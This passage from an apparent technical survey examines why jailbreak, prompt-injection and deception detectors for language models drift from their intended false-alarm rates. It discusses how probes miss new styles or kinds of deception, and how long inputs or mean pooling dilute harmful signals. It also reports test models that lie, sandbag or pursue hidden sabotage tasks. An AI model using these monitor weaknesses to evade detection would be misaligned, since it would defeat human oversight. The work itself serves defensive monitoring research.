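The probe on Llama-2 would have raised 198 false alarms per 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts, although its threshold was set to allow 50. The other detectors did no better as a group. MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, and GradSafe's from 7.8% to 30.4%. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the 5% limit on real traffic, and it caught less than 4% of the jailbreaks.

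The table also shows that testing only on curated prompts can overstate a detector's performance. A developer who used only Dolly would see an FPR near 5% and a TPR of 95.4% for the probe on Llama-2. No threshold achieved both rates on ToxicChat. The original threshold gave a TPR of 95.4% with an FPR of 19.8%, and resetting it lowered the FPR to 4.0% but also lowered the TPR to 70.5%.

### Other explanations for the gap

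With a sample of 200 prompts, the realised FPR can differ from its target by chance. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), researchers reset a probe's threshold for a 5% FPR on 100 benign prompts and tested it on 100 more from the same pool. The resulting rates ranged from 4% to 9% across models and layers. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore calculated how high the realised FPR could plausibly go by chance. If Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, it would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that bound, and most did so even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

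The two calibration sets also differed in size, so the researchers recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly set. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. They ran this control only for MTK, but chance and sample size together leave little of the gap to explain.

A more serious complication is that Dolly supplied calibration prompts as well as 300 of the 800 benign prompts in the example bank that MTK uses and that the linear probe was trained on. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts resemble them, and a detector that has learned from Dolly tends to give the whole collection low scores. The resulting threshold is too low for other traffic. This cannot be the whole explanation, since windowed perplexity learns from no such examples and still flagged between 12.2% and 17.4% of benign ToxicChat prompts.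 But it may well account for some of the probe's excess false alarms, and training a probe without Dolly would show how many.

It seems implausible that mislabelling alone explains the 23.2% false-alarm rate on Llama-2. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically and people do type jailbreaks into public chatbots. But to account for the whole rate, at least 19% of the prompts labelled benign would have to be target cases, even if the detector flagged every one. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers also changed the results little.

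The biggest uncertainty about the experiment is how far it applies to current systems. The four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the detectors are adaptations of the published versions. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides a check on a newer and larger model, Gemma-4-31B, using real messages for both calibration and testing. Karne set thresholds for a 1% FPR on 10,000 presumably benign WildChat prompts, then applied them to a second pool, filtered in the same way, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. Two probes, a third white-box detector and four text classifiers each flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the second pool. With 10,000 calibration prompts, sampling error is around a tenth of a percentage point, so the excess comes from differences in the traffic. The pools differ in language (46%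 of the WildChat prompts are English, against 79% from LMSYS), and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers that replace personal data, but Karne did not test which difference mattered.

Real traffic is a better source of calibration prompts than a curated collection, but it isn't sufficient. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real user prompts, than from the curated Dolly dataset to either, though the transfer was still inexact. Deployment traffic can also trigger fewer alarms than expected from the calibration prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' text classifiers, for example, refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic than of WildChat.

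### What detection remains at the intended rate

Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back near the budget, but the detectors missed more jailbreaks. The linear probe's mean TPR fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. Karne found a similar tradeoff with the larger model. To hold a 1% FPR on the LMSYS pool, the detectors needed thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The linear probe was also tested on 344 harmful requests that Gemma answered when they were worded mildly but refused when they were worded bluntly. It missed 270 of them at the old threshold and 326 at the new one.

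Losses on some families are much larger than the average across families. With thresholds from ToxicChat and a 5% FPR budget, MTK on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.918 on a family that Tehabsim and colleagues label SAA, but a TPR of only 0.2%. On Llama-2, the same family had an AUROC of 0.942 and a TPR of 11.4% at a realised FPR of 5.4%. Lowering the threshold until the FPR reached 7.6% would have caught every prompt in the family. So many scores lay just below the threshold that a small calibration error could decide whether the detector caught the family or missed it.

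The problem extended beyond MTK. Of the 16 pairs of white-box detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts on which the AUROC was at least 0.85 but the TPR was below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was excluded.

At a budget of 1%, the highest mean TPR of any white-box detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. The linear probes on the other three models caught between 18.8% and 36.3% of jailbreaks. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC of all, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of jailbreaks, less than half as many as the linear probe, whose AUROC was 0.938.

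If a detector misses a family of malicious prompts, its developer may want to add examples of that family to the reference data, which affect the score itself. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK. They replaced 200 of its 600 malicious prompts from one source with prompts resembling SAA, none of them in the test set, and recalibrated the threshold each time. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts.

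| Monitored model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

The entries are TPRs at a 5% budget, averaged over three versions of the bank. The control left SAA detection on Llama-3 at 0.2%, so the content of the new examples caused the gain there. The targeted change improved SAA detection on three models, with a moderate loss on other attack families, but on Mistral it made detection worse for SAA and nearly useless for everything else. These results come from one detector with an unusual design. It looks for any departure from the pattern of benign prompts, so adding malicious examples does not simply teach it what to flag. The results are no reason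 to expect the same losses from a linear probe, but they mean that a developer who changes the reference data has to retest every family at a newly set threshold.

The random choice of reference data also affects results. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's bank at random and kept everything else fixed, its TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. The MTK software comes with one random seed for each model, and these seeds ranked first or second among 50 by mean AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but anyone who relies on a published result from a single draw should expect to do somewhat worse.

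### An overall rate made of unequal groups

The alarm rate can change even when no group of users behaves differently and the detector treats each group as it did before. Suppose that 95% of benign traffic comes from a group with an FPR of 0.5%, and the other 5% from a group with an FPR of 10.5%. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%,

which meets a budget of 1% exactly. Then the service becomes popular with the second group, whose share doubles:

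0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 10.5% = 1.5%.

False alarms rise by half. An operator who sees only the total might suspect an attack or a fault in the probe, even though neither group's false-alarm rate has changed. The operator could have predicted the new total from each group's rate and its new share of traffic.

In this example, the second group sends 5% of the benign traffic and receives more than half of the false alarms. If false alarms are independent across requests, someone who sends 20 requests has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in the first group and an 89% chance in the second. When an alarm blocks the answer, the service is close to unusable for the second group, and it already was before the overall rate rose. This group might be people who write in a language that was rare in the training data, or nurses and security engineers whose ordinary questions contain words associated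 with harm.

Differences between groups are hard to establish from small tests. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety system, found that the system flagged 4.3% of harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of harmless English texts, but the confidence intervals overlap. All the false alarms on the Ukrainian originals were on texts that differed from harmful ones by only a small edit. The false-alarm rate on English test items translated into Ukrainian was 0.8%, so the difficulty of the items is a more likely cause than the language. An operator comparing groups in live traffic would face the same problem, because groups differ in what they ask as well as in how they write.

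If groups of traffic really do differ, the operator can give each group its own threshold or use one threshold strict enough for all. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) illustrates the second option with watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that reveal which model wrote a text. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on one model's unmarked text flagged 4.7% of human writing and 4.1% of text from another family of models. Calibrating on four sources of text that should not be flagged kept the false positive rate for each near 1%, with a modest loss of detection.

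If a misuse detector uses a single threshold, setting it high enough to limit false alarms in the group with high benign scores makes it miss more misuse in every group. Separate thresholds confine those extra misses to the high-scoring group, but the operator must be able to recognise that group, and an attacker who can pass as a member gets its higher threshold. Each group also needs a large enough calibration set of its own.

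### The same failure in other detectors

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* looks at an internal score of a different kind, which a classifier computes from the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B (the numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones). The researchers trained the classifier on BeaverTails, a collection of safe and harmful prompts, and tested it on others. They reported F1, which combines precision and TPR:

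F1 = 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR).

On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at the frozen threshold fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving only the threshold, using labelled WildJailbreak prompts, raised F1 to 0.664. At first sight, a large part of the drop in F1 came from a misplaced threshold.

But F1 includes precision, so it can fall when only the mix of safe and harmful prompts changes. The researchers therefore weighted the two classes equally in both collections and picked the threshold on BeaverTails under those weights. On WildJailbreak, that threshold gave an F1 of 0.790, against 0.796 for the best possible threshold. The mix of prompts therefore explained most of the threshold's apparent failure, at least for this score. The gap remained larger for two other internal scores, one modelled on HiddenDetect and one based on the model's refusal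 direction. Realised FPR avoids this ambiguity because it uses only benign cases.

Measured that way, the attention score missed target cases without raising extra false alarms. Its threshold had been set for a 1% false positive rate, but on WildJailbreak it flagged only 0.2% of benign prompts and caught only 3% of target cases. On JailbreakBench, a third collection, every score, harmful or benign, fell below the 1% threshold, so the detector raised no alarms until the researchers recalibrated it on benign prompts from that collection. An operator who watched only for complaints about false alarms would have missed both failures.

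Detectors that read only text have the same problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested four detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page to redirect the model that reads it. Three were published classifiers, and the fourth was a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that judged whether a text contained an injection. Biswas set all four thresholds for a 1% FPR on 399 benign prompts and then froze them.

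| Detector | FPR on benign documents | FPR on benign prompts with trigger words | AUROC on injections that change the task | TPR on the same injections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 0.424 | 30.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 14.5% | 19.2% | 0.625 | 30.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 2.7% | 13.0% | 0.585 | 3.3% |
| Language model as judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.909 | 19.5% |

The prompts with trigger words are harmless but deliberately contain vocabulary typical of attacks, so 46% is not an estimate for everyday traffic. The documents all come from one benchmark. Even so, the range is wide for detectors with the same nominal FPR. ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of harmless documents than of documents with a hidden instruction.

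Recalibration does not fix a detector in that state. When Biswas reset the thresholds for a 1% FPR on the benign documents, ProtectAI-v2 caught 0.7% of these injections, the larger Prompt-Guard caught 4.0%, and the smaller one caught none. The judge, however, has a high AUROC, but it scores all kinds of documents so low that the frozen threshold flags one harmless document in a thousand and misses four injections out of five. A lower threshold should catch many of the injections it misses.

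*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports the most extreme example, a guardrail that accumulates a risk score over a conversation. A threshold of 0.018, set on one benchmark, flagged all 120 benign chat sessions in a sample. Thresholds of 0.643 and 0.994, set on two versions of another benchmark, flagged none of roughly 1,000 sessions. The lack of flags offers little reassurance, because long benign conversations tended to drive the score to a value that happened to lie below both thresholds.

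White-box detectors, like other detectors, need recalibration when ordinary traffic changes. Unlike the others, their scores also depend on the monitored model, so a threshold may need resetting after a model update even if users behave as before.

### Calibrating on the service's own traffic

Adjusting the score sometimes removes much of the shift. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe for language-model agents that flagged 83% to 97% of prompts from three ordinary benchmarks of questions, programming and mathematics without normalisation, and none with it. With normalisation, the probe also raised no alarms on 1,489 benign responses in a separate test, although those came from benchmarks too. Two of the monitored models still needed a threshold calibrated on a sample of each deployment's benign traffic.

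A sample of deployment traffic is easy to collect by running the detector in shadow mode, but it arrives without labels. If an operator aiming for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) picks the threshold that 1% of all traffic exceeds, any target cases above the threshold count toward that 1%. Suppose that 0.5% of the traffic consists of target cases and 80% of them score above the threshold. Target cases that raise an alarm then make up 0.4% of all traffic, which leaves an FPR of about 0.6%. The threshold is higher than intended, so the detector misses target cases that it could have caught at a 1% FPR.

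Cleaning the sample with an automatic filter carries the opposite risk. A filter that removes everything that looks harmful also removes the benign cases most likely to score high, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or an engineer's question about malware. Without them, the threshold comes out too low, and users like these get the false alarms. Human review of the highest-scoring cases avoids both errors. Reviewers need to read only the cases near and above the prospective threshold, because the rest don't affect where it ends up. In a sample of 10,000 conversations with a false-alarm budget of 1%, that means reading a few hundred.

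## When the cases to be caught differ from those in training

An operator can recalibrate on fresh benign traffic every month, hold the FPR at 1%, and still lose most detections, because the quantile rule uses only benign scores. If attackers change their methods, or the monitored model starts to deceive in a way not covered by the training examples, target cases may score lower while the false alarms stay the same. When target cases are rare, the total number of alarms also barely changes.

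### How a probe loses a target case

A linear probe learns one direction, w, along which the target examples in its training data score higher than the benign ones. New target cases may differ from benign cases just as much, but in another direction. If d is the average hidden state of the new target cases minus that of the benign cases, the new target cases score higher by w·d on average. This gap shrinks as the angle between w and d grows, and it is zero when the two are perpendicular.

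Suppose again that scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 2.326. The target cases always lie three standard deviations from the benign ones, and only the angle changes:

| Angle between w and d | Average target score | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.856 |
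| 90° | 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.500 |
| 120° | −1.5 | 1% | below 0.01% | 0.144 |

The benign cases are the same in every row, so the FPR doesn't change. At 90° the detector flags target cases no more often than benign ones, although a new probe along d would catch 75% of the target cases. Beyond 90° target cases tend to score below benign ones, so the AUROC drops under 0.5.

Real hidden states vary far more along some directions than along others, so the plain angle is a poor guide. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a corrected measure. For two probes w_A and w_B, trained on different kinds of falsehood, it is

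w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one data set ranked the cases in another, against 56% for the plain angle. But computing it requires a probe trained on the new cases, so it can explain a failure but not warn of one.

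### Behaviour, style, topic and authorship

New target cases can differ from the training examples in several ways, and a probe that handles one difference may fail on another. The behaviour may change, as when a probe trained on lies told under instruction is applied to a model that lies to please a user. The model may also tell the same kind of lie in a different style or about a different topic. Another possible difference is who wrote the responses. Researchers call a response on-policy if the monitored model wrote it, and off-policy if they took it from elsewhere and ran it through the model to obtain hidden states. Off-policy examples are easy to obtain and can be used with many models, but a detector that monitors a deployed model's answers must work on on-policy ones.

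A test that changes only the topic can make a probe look more general than it is. *Rift* (2026) reports probes on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that were trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on lies about the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations. But the lies on all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it.

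### Three studies of deception probes

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar target cases concerns deception by the monitored model. The most influential design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, February 2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each training example pairs a simple factual statement with a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The statement is supplied as the model's response, so the training data are off-policy. A logistic regression is then trained to predict, from the hidden state of each response token, which prompt the model received. The last five tokens are excluded, so the input stops at "The blue whale is the", before the next word makes the statement true or false. The aim is to detect an intention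 to deceive, regardless of the facts in question.

The probe transferred well from these simple statements to more elaborate deception. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model conceals insider trading or sandbags, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. However, the probe sometimes fired on honest responses. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may respond partly to the difference between factual and creative writing.

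Natarajan and colleagues tested the design in Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of on-policy responses. With the original pair of prompts, the mean AUROC was only 0.689, and on sandbagging it was 0.518. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B and wrote its own responses, so the test was not a direct replication, but the results show that a high AUROC on one model is weak evidence of a high AUROC on another.

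The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the factual statements for 2.5%. A developer who wants a more general probe therefore gains little by collecting more factual statements. Next, the researchers wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and other variations on the original wording. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each test set raised it by 0.108, to 0.797.

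The second gain is overstated because the researchers chose each probe by its result on the same test set, and even among equally good probes, one will score highest by luck. To check for this, they chose a probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. It ranked first in 45% of cases, against 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. This check still requires labelled examples of the kind of deception the operator expects. On synthetic tests of a single known type, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Knowing the type in advance seems to help, though less reliably than one would expect from the gain of 0.108.

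On MASK, one of the ten test sets, the original probe tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones, with an AUROC of 0.374. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Training a probe with prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

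They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and consider combining several specialised probes. Each extra probe adds its own false alarms, so combining probes requires stricter thresholds to keep the same overall FPR. If 16 probes each have an FPR of 1%, up to 16% of benign cases could raise at least one alarm. An operator could guarantee an overall FPR of at most 1% by limiting each probe to 0.0625%, but the probe in the example above would then catch 41% of its own type of deception instead of 75%. The real loss would probably be smaller, since many of the 16 probes gave similar scores and would often raise the same false alarms.

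Kumar tested how changes of style affect probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained to separate answers given under honest and deceptive system prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. When Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, formal academic prose and sarcasm, the mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. Kumar's explanation is that the probes relied partly on incidental style differences between honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models follow a style instruction so closely that those differences disappear.

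Adding four of the styles to the training data appeared to solve the problem. On the four styles left out, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar attributes the collapse of the largest model's probe entirely to narrow training data, but the two experiments on that model used different layers. At layer 27, the probe trained without the extra styles had a mean AUROC of 0.485 on the four held-out styles. At layer 34, a probe trained without them reached 0.921, and adding them raised it by 0.062. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and a developer who tested only on ordinary text would have had no reason to prefer layer 34.

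It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception at all. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, because the model failed to lie as instructed. The probes separated both these answers and real lies from honest answers with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They may have detected an intention to deceive, or only a prompt that asks for deception. A model that deceives on its own initiative would have no such prompt, and Kumar leaves open whether the results extend to that case.

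### Narrow training data or no common direction

These failures have two competing explanations. The model may represent all deception along a common direction that the probe misses because its training examples are too narrow, in which case training on more varied examples should fix the problem. Alternatively, different kinds of deception may have no direction in common, and then no single linear probe can catch them all.

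One of Kumar's two results against a common direction is weak evidence. A probe restricted to one dimension of the hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on five dimensions exceeded 0.90. That one dimension was the first principal component, the direction along which the training data vary most, which need not be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers. A linear probe on the full hidden state also scores along a single direction, and its AUROC was 0.998.

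Probes also failed to transfer between kinds of deception, which is the stronger result. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, and one trained on MASK had an AUROC of 0.402 on the instructed lies. Retraining at the layer that suits the new data did not help on average. The first probe would rank cases quite well if its sign were reversed, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to discover this.

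A probe that fails to transfer has learned the wrong direction, but a better one may exist. Ying and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types, such as definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with the user. The probes did equally badly on an "expectation-inverted" set, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. The failure on that set is partly due to how it defines a lie, since a probe that accurately tracks truth should not flag true statements.

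When the researchers trained one probe on all the data sets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe for that set. This model therefore has a direction that works for all of them, although training the narrower probes did not find it. This is good evidence against the claim that failed transfer rules out a common direction. But the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind it was tested on, so we can't tell from its success whether it would detect a kind of deception that nobody has collected examples of yet.

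Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, come closer to that situation. They trained probes only on role-played deception, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on other kinds. They first reduced each hidden state to its 100 leading principal components, then searched for a subset of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. In the most successful search, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind, and stopped after 8 to 15 components. The weights still came from role-play. On the two harder test sets, the AUROCs were:

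| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on role-play, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The hidden states contained the information needed for the new task. The role-play examples were enough to find suitable weights for that task, but not to identify which components to use. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full hidden state.

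The second row of the table shows the only attempt here to make the choice without examples of the new kind. A language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. On the insider-trading set, this closed 78% of the gap to the search with labelled data, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. All of these results come from one small model and one training set, but they are consistent with Ying and colleagues' view that narrow training is at least part of the problem. The dispute matters less for an operator facing an unknown kind of deception, because a common direction is of little use until someone has the examples to find it.

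### High-stakes conversations and a few labelled examples

Probes for a conversation's subject transfer better than probes for deception. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic text and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Five of the six consist of real text. The team varied the training data by having GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages about each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple classifier could label from single words such as "minor".

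The 43% detection rate at an FPR of 1% and the best text-based monitor's 55% both come from these outside collections. AUROC would have misled a developer here too, because a prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower AUROC than the probes but caught more target cases at that FPR. Some features of the test probably inflate the results of all the detectors. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of a target case stayed the same even though the style of the text changed. The researchers also discarded ambiguous conversations, which a deployed monitor would have to score.

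Handwritten prompts revealed some of the cues the probe used. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Calling money laundering "responsible" could make the probe miss it, and a request for ways to harass people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

A few labelled conversations from the new setting can improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues started with a probe trained on synthetic text and trained it further on examples from the four collections that had enough to spare, half of them high-stakes and half not. As few as 32 examples improved the mean AUROC significantly, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest text-based monitor. Even with 256 examples, a probe first trained on the synthetic data did better than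 one trained only on the new examples. The comparison with Llama somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers did not train any text-based monitor on the same examples. They also measured the gain as AUROC, so the improvement in detection at an FPR of 1% is unknown.

Finding those examples may be the harder part. Half of the 32 are target cases. If one conversation in 1,000 is a target case, an operator who labels randomly chosen conversations would have to read about 16,000 to find 16. Reading the highest-scoring conversations is faster, but it mostly turns up cases that the detector already catches.

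### Training on text that the model did not write

Examples of the target behaviour written by the monitored model are often even scarcer, because developers want to catch sabotage or deception before it happens. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a third-party summary of a paper with the same title, describes a comparison of four kinds of training data. In three of them the monitored model wrote the responses, either naturally, under an incentive to misbehave, or on instruction. The fourth was off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write the responses. Probes for behaviour that is evident from the text generalised well, but probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging were highly sensitive to a change of domain. The paper proposes testing probes on responses written under an incentive to misbehave, to predict failures in real monitoring.

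A recent study of sabotage had more encouraging results with off-policy data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Almost none of the transcripts came from the models they monitored. They tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user had not asked for. After each action, the monitor added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

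In one set of simulated workplaces, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text-based monitor, which saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out.

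Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless steps in the evaluated data, so the false positive rate was 1% by construction. The detection rates show how far the two groups of scores overlap on these tasks, but not whether the same threshold would produce 1% false alarms with another agent or another set of tasks. The researchers also tailored the question to the second benchmark, asking about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions caused false positives. They warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

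The study shows that a probe trained on text written by other models can still rank a large agent's actions well. It does not settle how much it matters who wrote the text, because its data are also far larger and more varied than those of earlier probes, and some of its probes combine many layers and tokens.

### Whether internal access helps

Kramár and colleagues conclude from their work on cyber misuse that changes in the data remain a difficult problem for both probes and text-based classifiers. A developer whose probe misses unfamiliar target cases may therefore not solve the problem by switching to a text-based classifier.

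*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a monitor gains from the exact hidden states that produced an answer. In the main experiment, four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters judged whether a forum poster was in the wrong, after the user hinted at an answer. The monitor was a small set of additional weights that became active after the answer and read the model's stored internal states. Its task was to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

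For comparison, the researchers ran altered copies of each conversation through the same model and trained other monitors on the resulting states. One copy paraphrased the user's text, another kept the words but changed the chat format, and a third added a system prompt. Monitors trained on the original states had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the reformatted copy and 0.87 to 0.91 for the paraphrase. Across all the experiments, which included a second task about hostile instructions in code submissions, monitors trained on the original states outperformed the best alternative by at most 0.014.

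The advantage was often larger for posts where the paraphrase changed the correct label, meaning that the model's answer without the hint depended on the exact wording. All the monitors did worse on these posts than on the others. The largest drop, up to 0.275 in AUROC, was for a simple baseline that uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers.

These figures suggest that much of a monitor's success can come from the model's general representation of a text, and less from traces of the particular decision. They do not show how probes behave after deployment, because Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested each monitor on the same kind of copy, never on an unfamiliar one. Nor do they compare probes with purely text-based detectors, since even the altered copies gave the monitor hidden states from the same model.

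Access to a model's internal states helps most clearly when the text alone cannot identify the target case. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a model that had already been trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial is a lie from one version and honest from another, so a detector that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. Their most flexible probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight. But most of the benefit did not require a trained probe. When the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies, the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

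The labels in such tests are uncertain, because training a model to pursue a goal and deny it does not guarantee that the model believes it has that goal. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that some commonly used test models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. In the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. The researchers argue that without the example the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case its denials were not lies and the probe was right not to flag them.

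## Long inputs and repeated checks

A detector that recognises a request in a short prompt may miss the same request in a long one. If a user pastes a request for help with a cyberattack into a large body of code, the detector has to combine many more token scores into one number. If an agent takes hundreds of harmless steps before a harmful one, the detector has to compare many more numbers with the threshold. Either change can move the operating point.

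### How pooling turns length into a shift

Twenty harmful tokens make up 10% of a 200-token prompt but only 0.1% of a 20,000-token one, so a detector that averages token scores gives them a hundredth of the weight in the longer prompt. A detector that uses the maximum score avoids this dilution, because one high score is enough to trigger it at any length. However, it is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a long benign prompt, which contains more tokens that could cross the threshold by chance.

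To see the size of both effects, let the scores of benign tokens follow N(0, 1) and those of the 20 harmful tokens N(4, 1), all independent. A developer sets each threshold for an FPR of 1% on benign prompts of 200 tokens, applies it to prompts of 20,000 tokens, and then recalibrates at the new length:

| Pooling | Prompt length | Length used for calibration | FPR | TPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
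| Mean | 200 | 200 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| Mean | 20,000 | 200 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Mean | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 4% |
| Maximum | 200 | 200 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| Maximum | 20,000 | 200 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Maximum | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 98% |

If the threshold stays fixed as prompts get longer, the mean misses harmful prompts and the maximum flags benign ones. Recalibration works only for the maximum, whose threshold has to rise from 3.89 to 4.89. The mean has lost most of its signal because the harmful tokens in a prompt of n tokens raise it by 80/n, while its random variation among benign prompts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The ratio of the two is 80/√n, which is ten times smaller at 20,000 tokens than at 200.

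Real token scores are neither independent nor normally distributed. A long security manual may contain many passages that resemble an attack, so recalibrating the threshold for a maximum score will probably lose more detections in practice than it does here.

### Counting false alarms over many checks

The same arithmetic applies when a detector makes several decisions about one case. Suppose an operator checks every step of an agent's task but chooses the whole task as the alarm unit, so that a benign task counts as one false alarm if any of its steps raises an alarm. If each of n checks has an FPR of p and the checks are independent, the chance that none raises an alarm is (1 − p)^n, and therefore

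FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An FPR of 5% per check becomes 40% over 10 checks, and 1% becomes 63% over 100. The 63% matches the figure for the maximum above because a 20,000-token prompt contains 100 stretches of 200 tokens.

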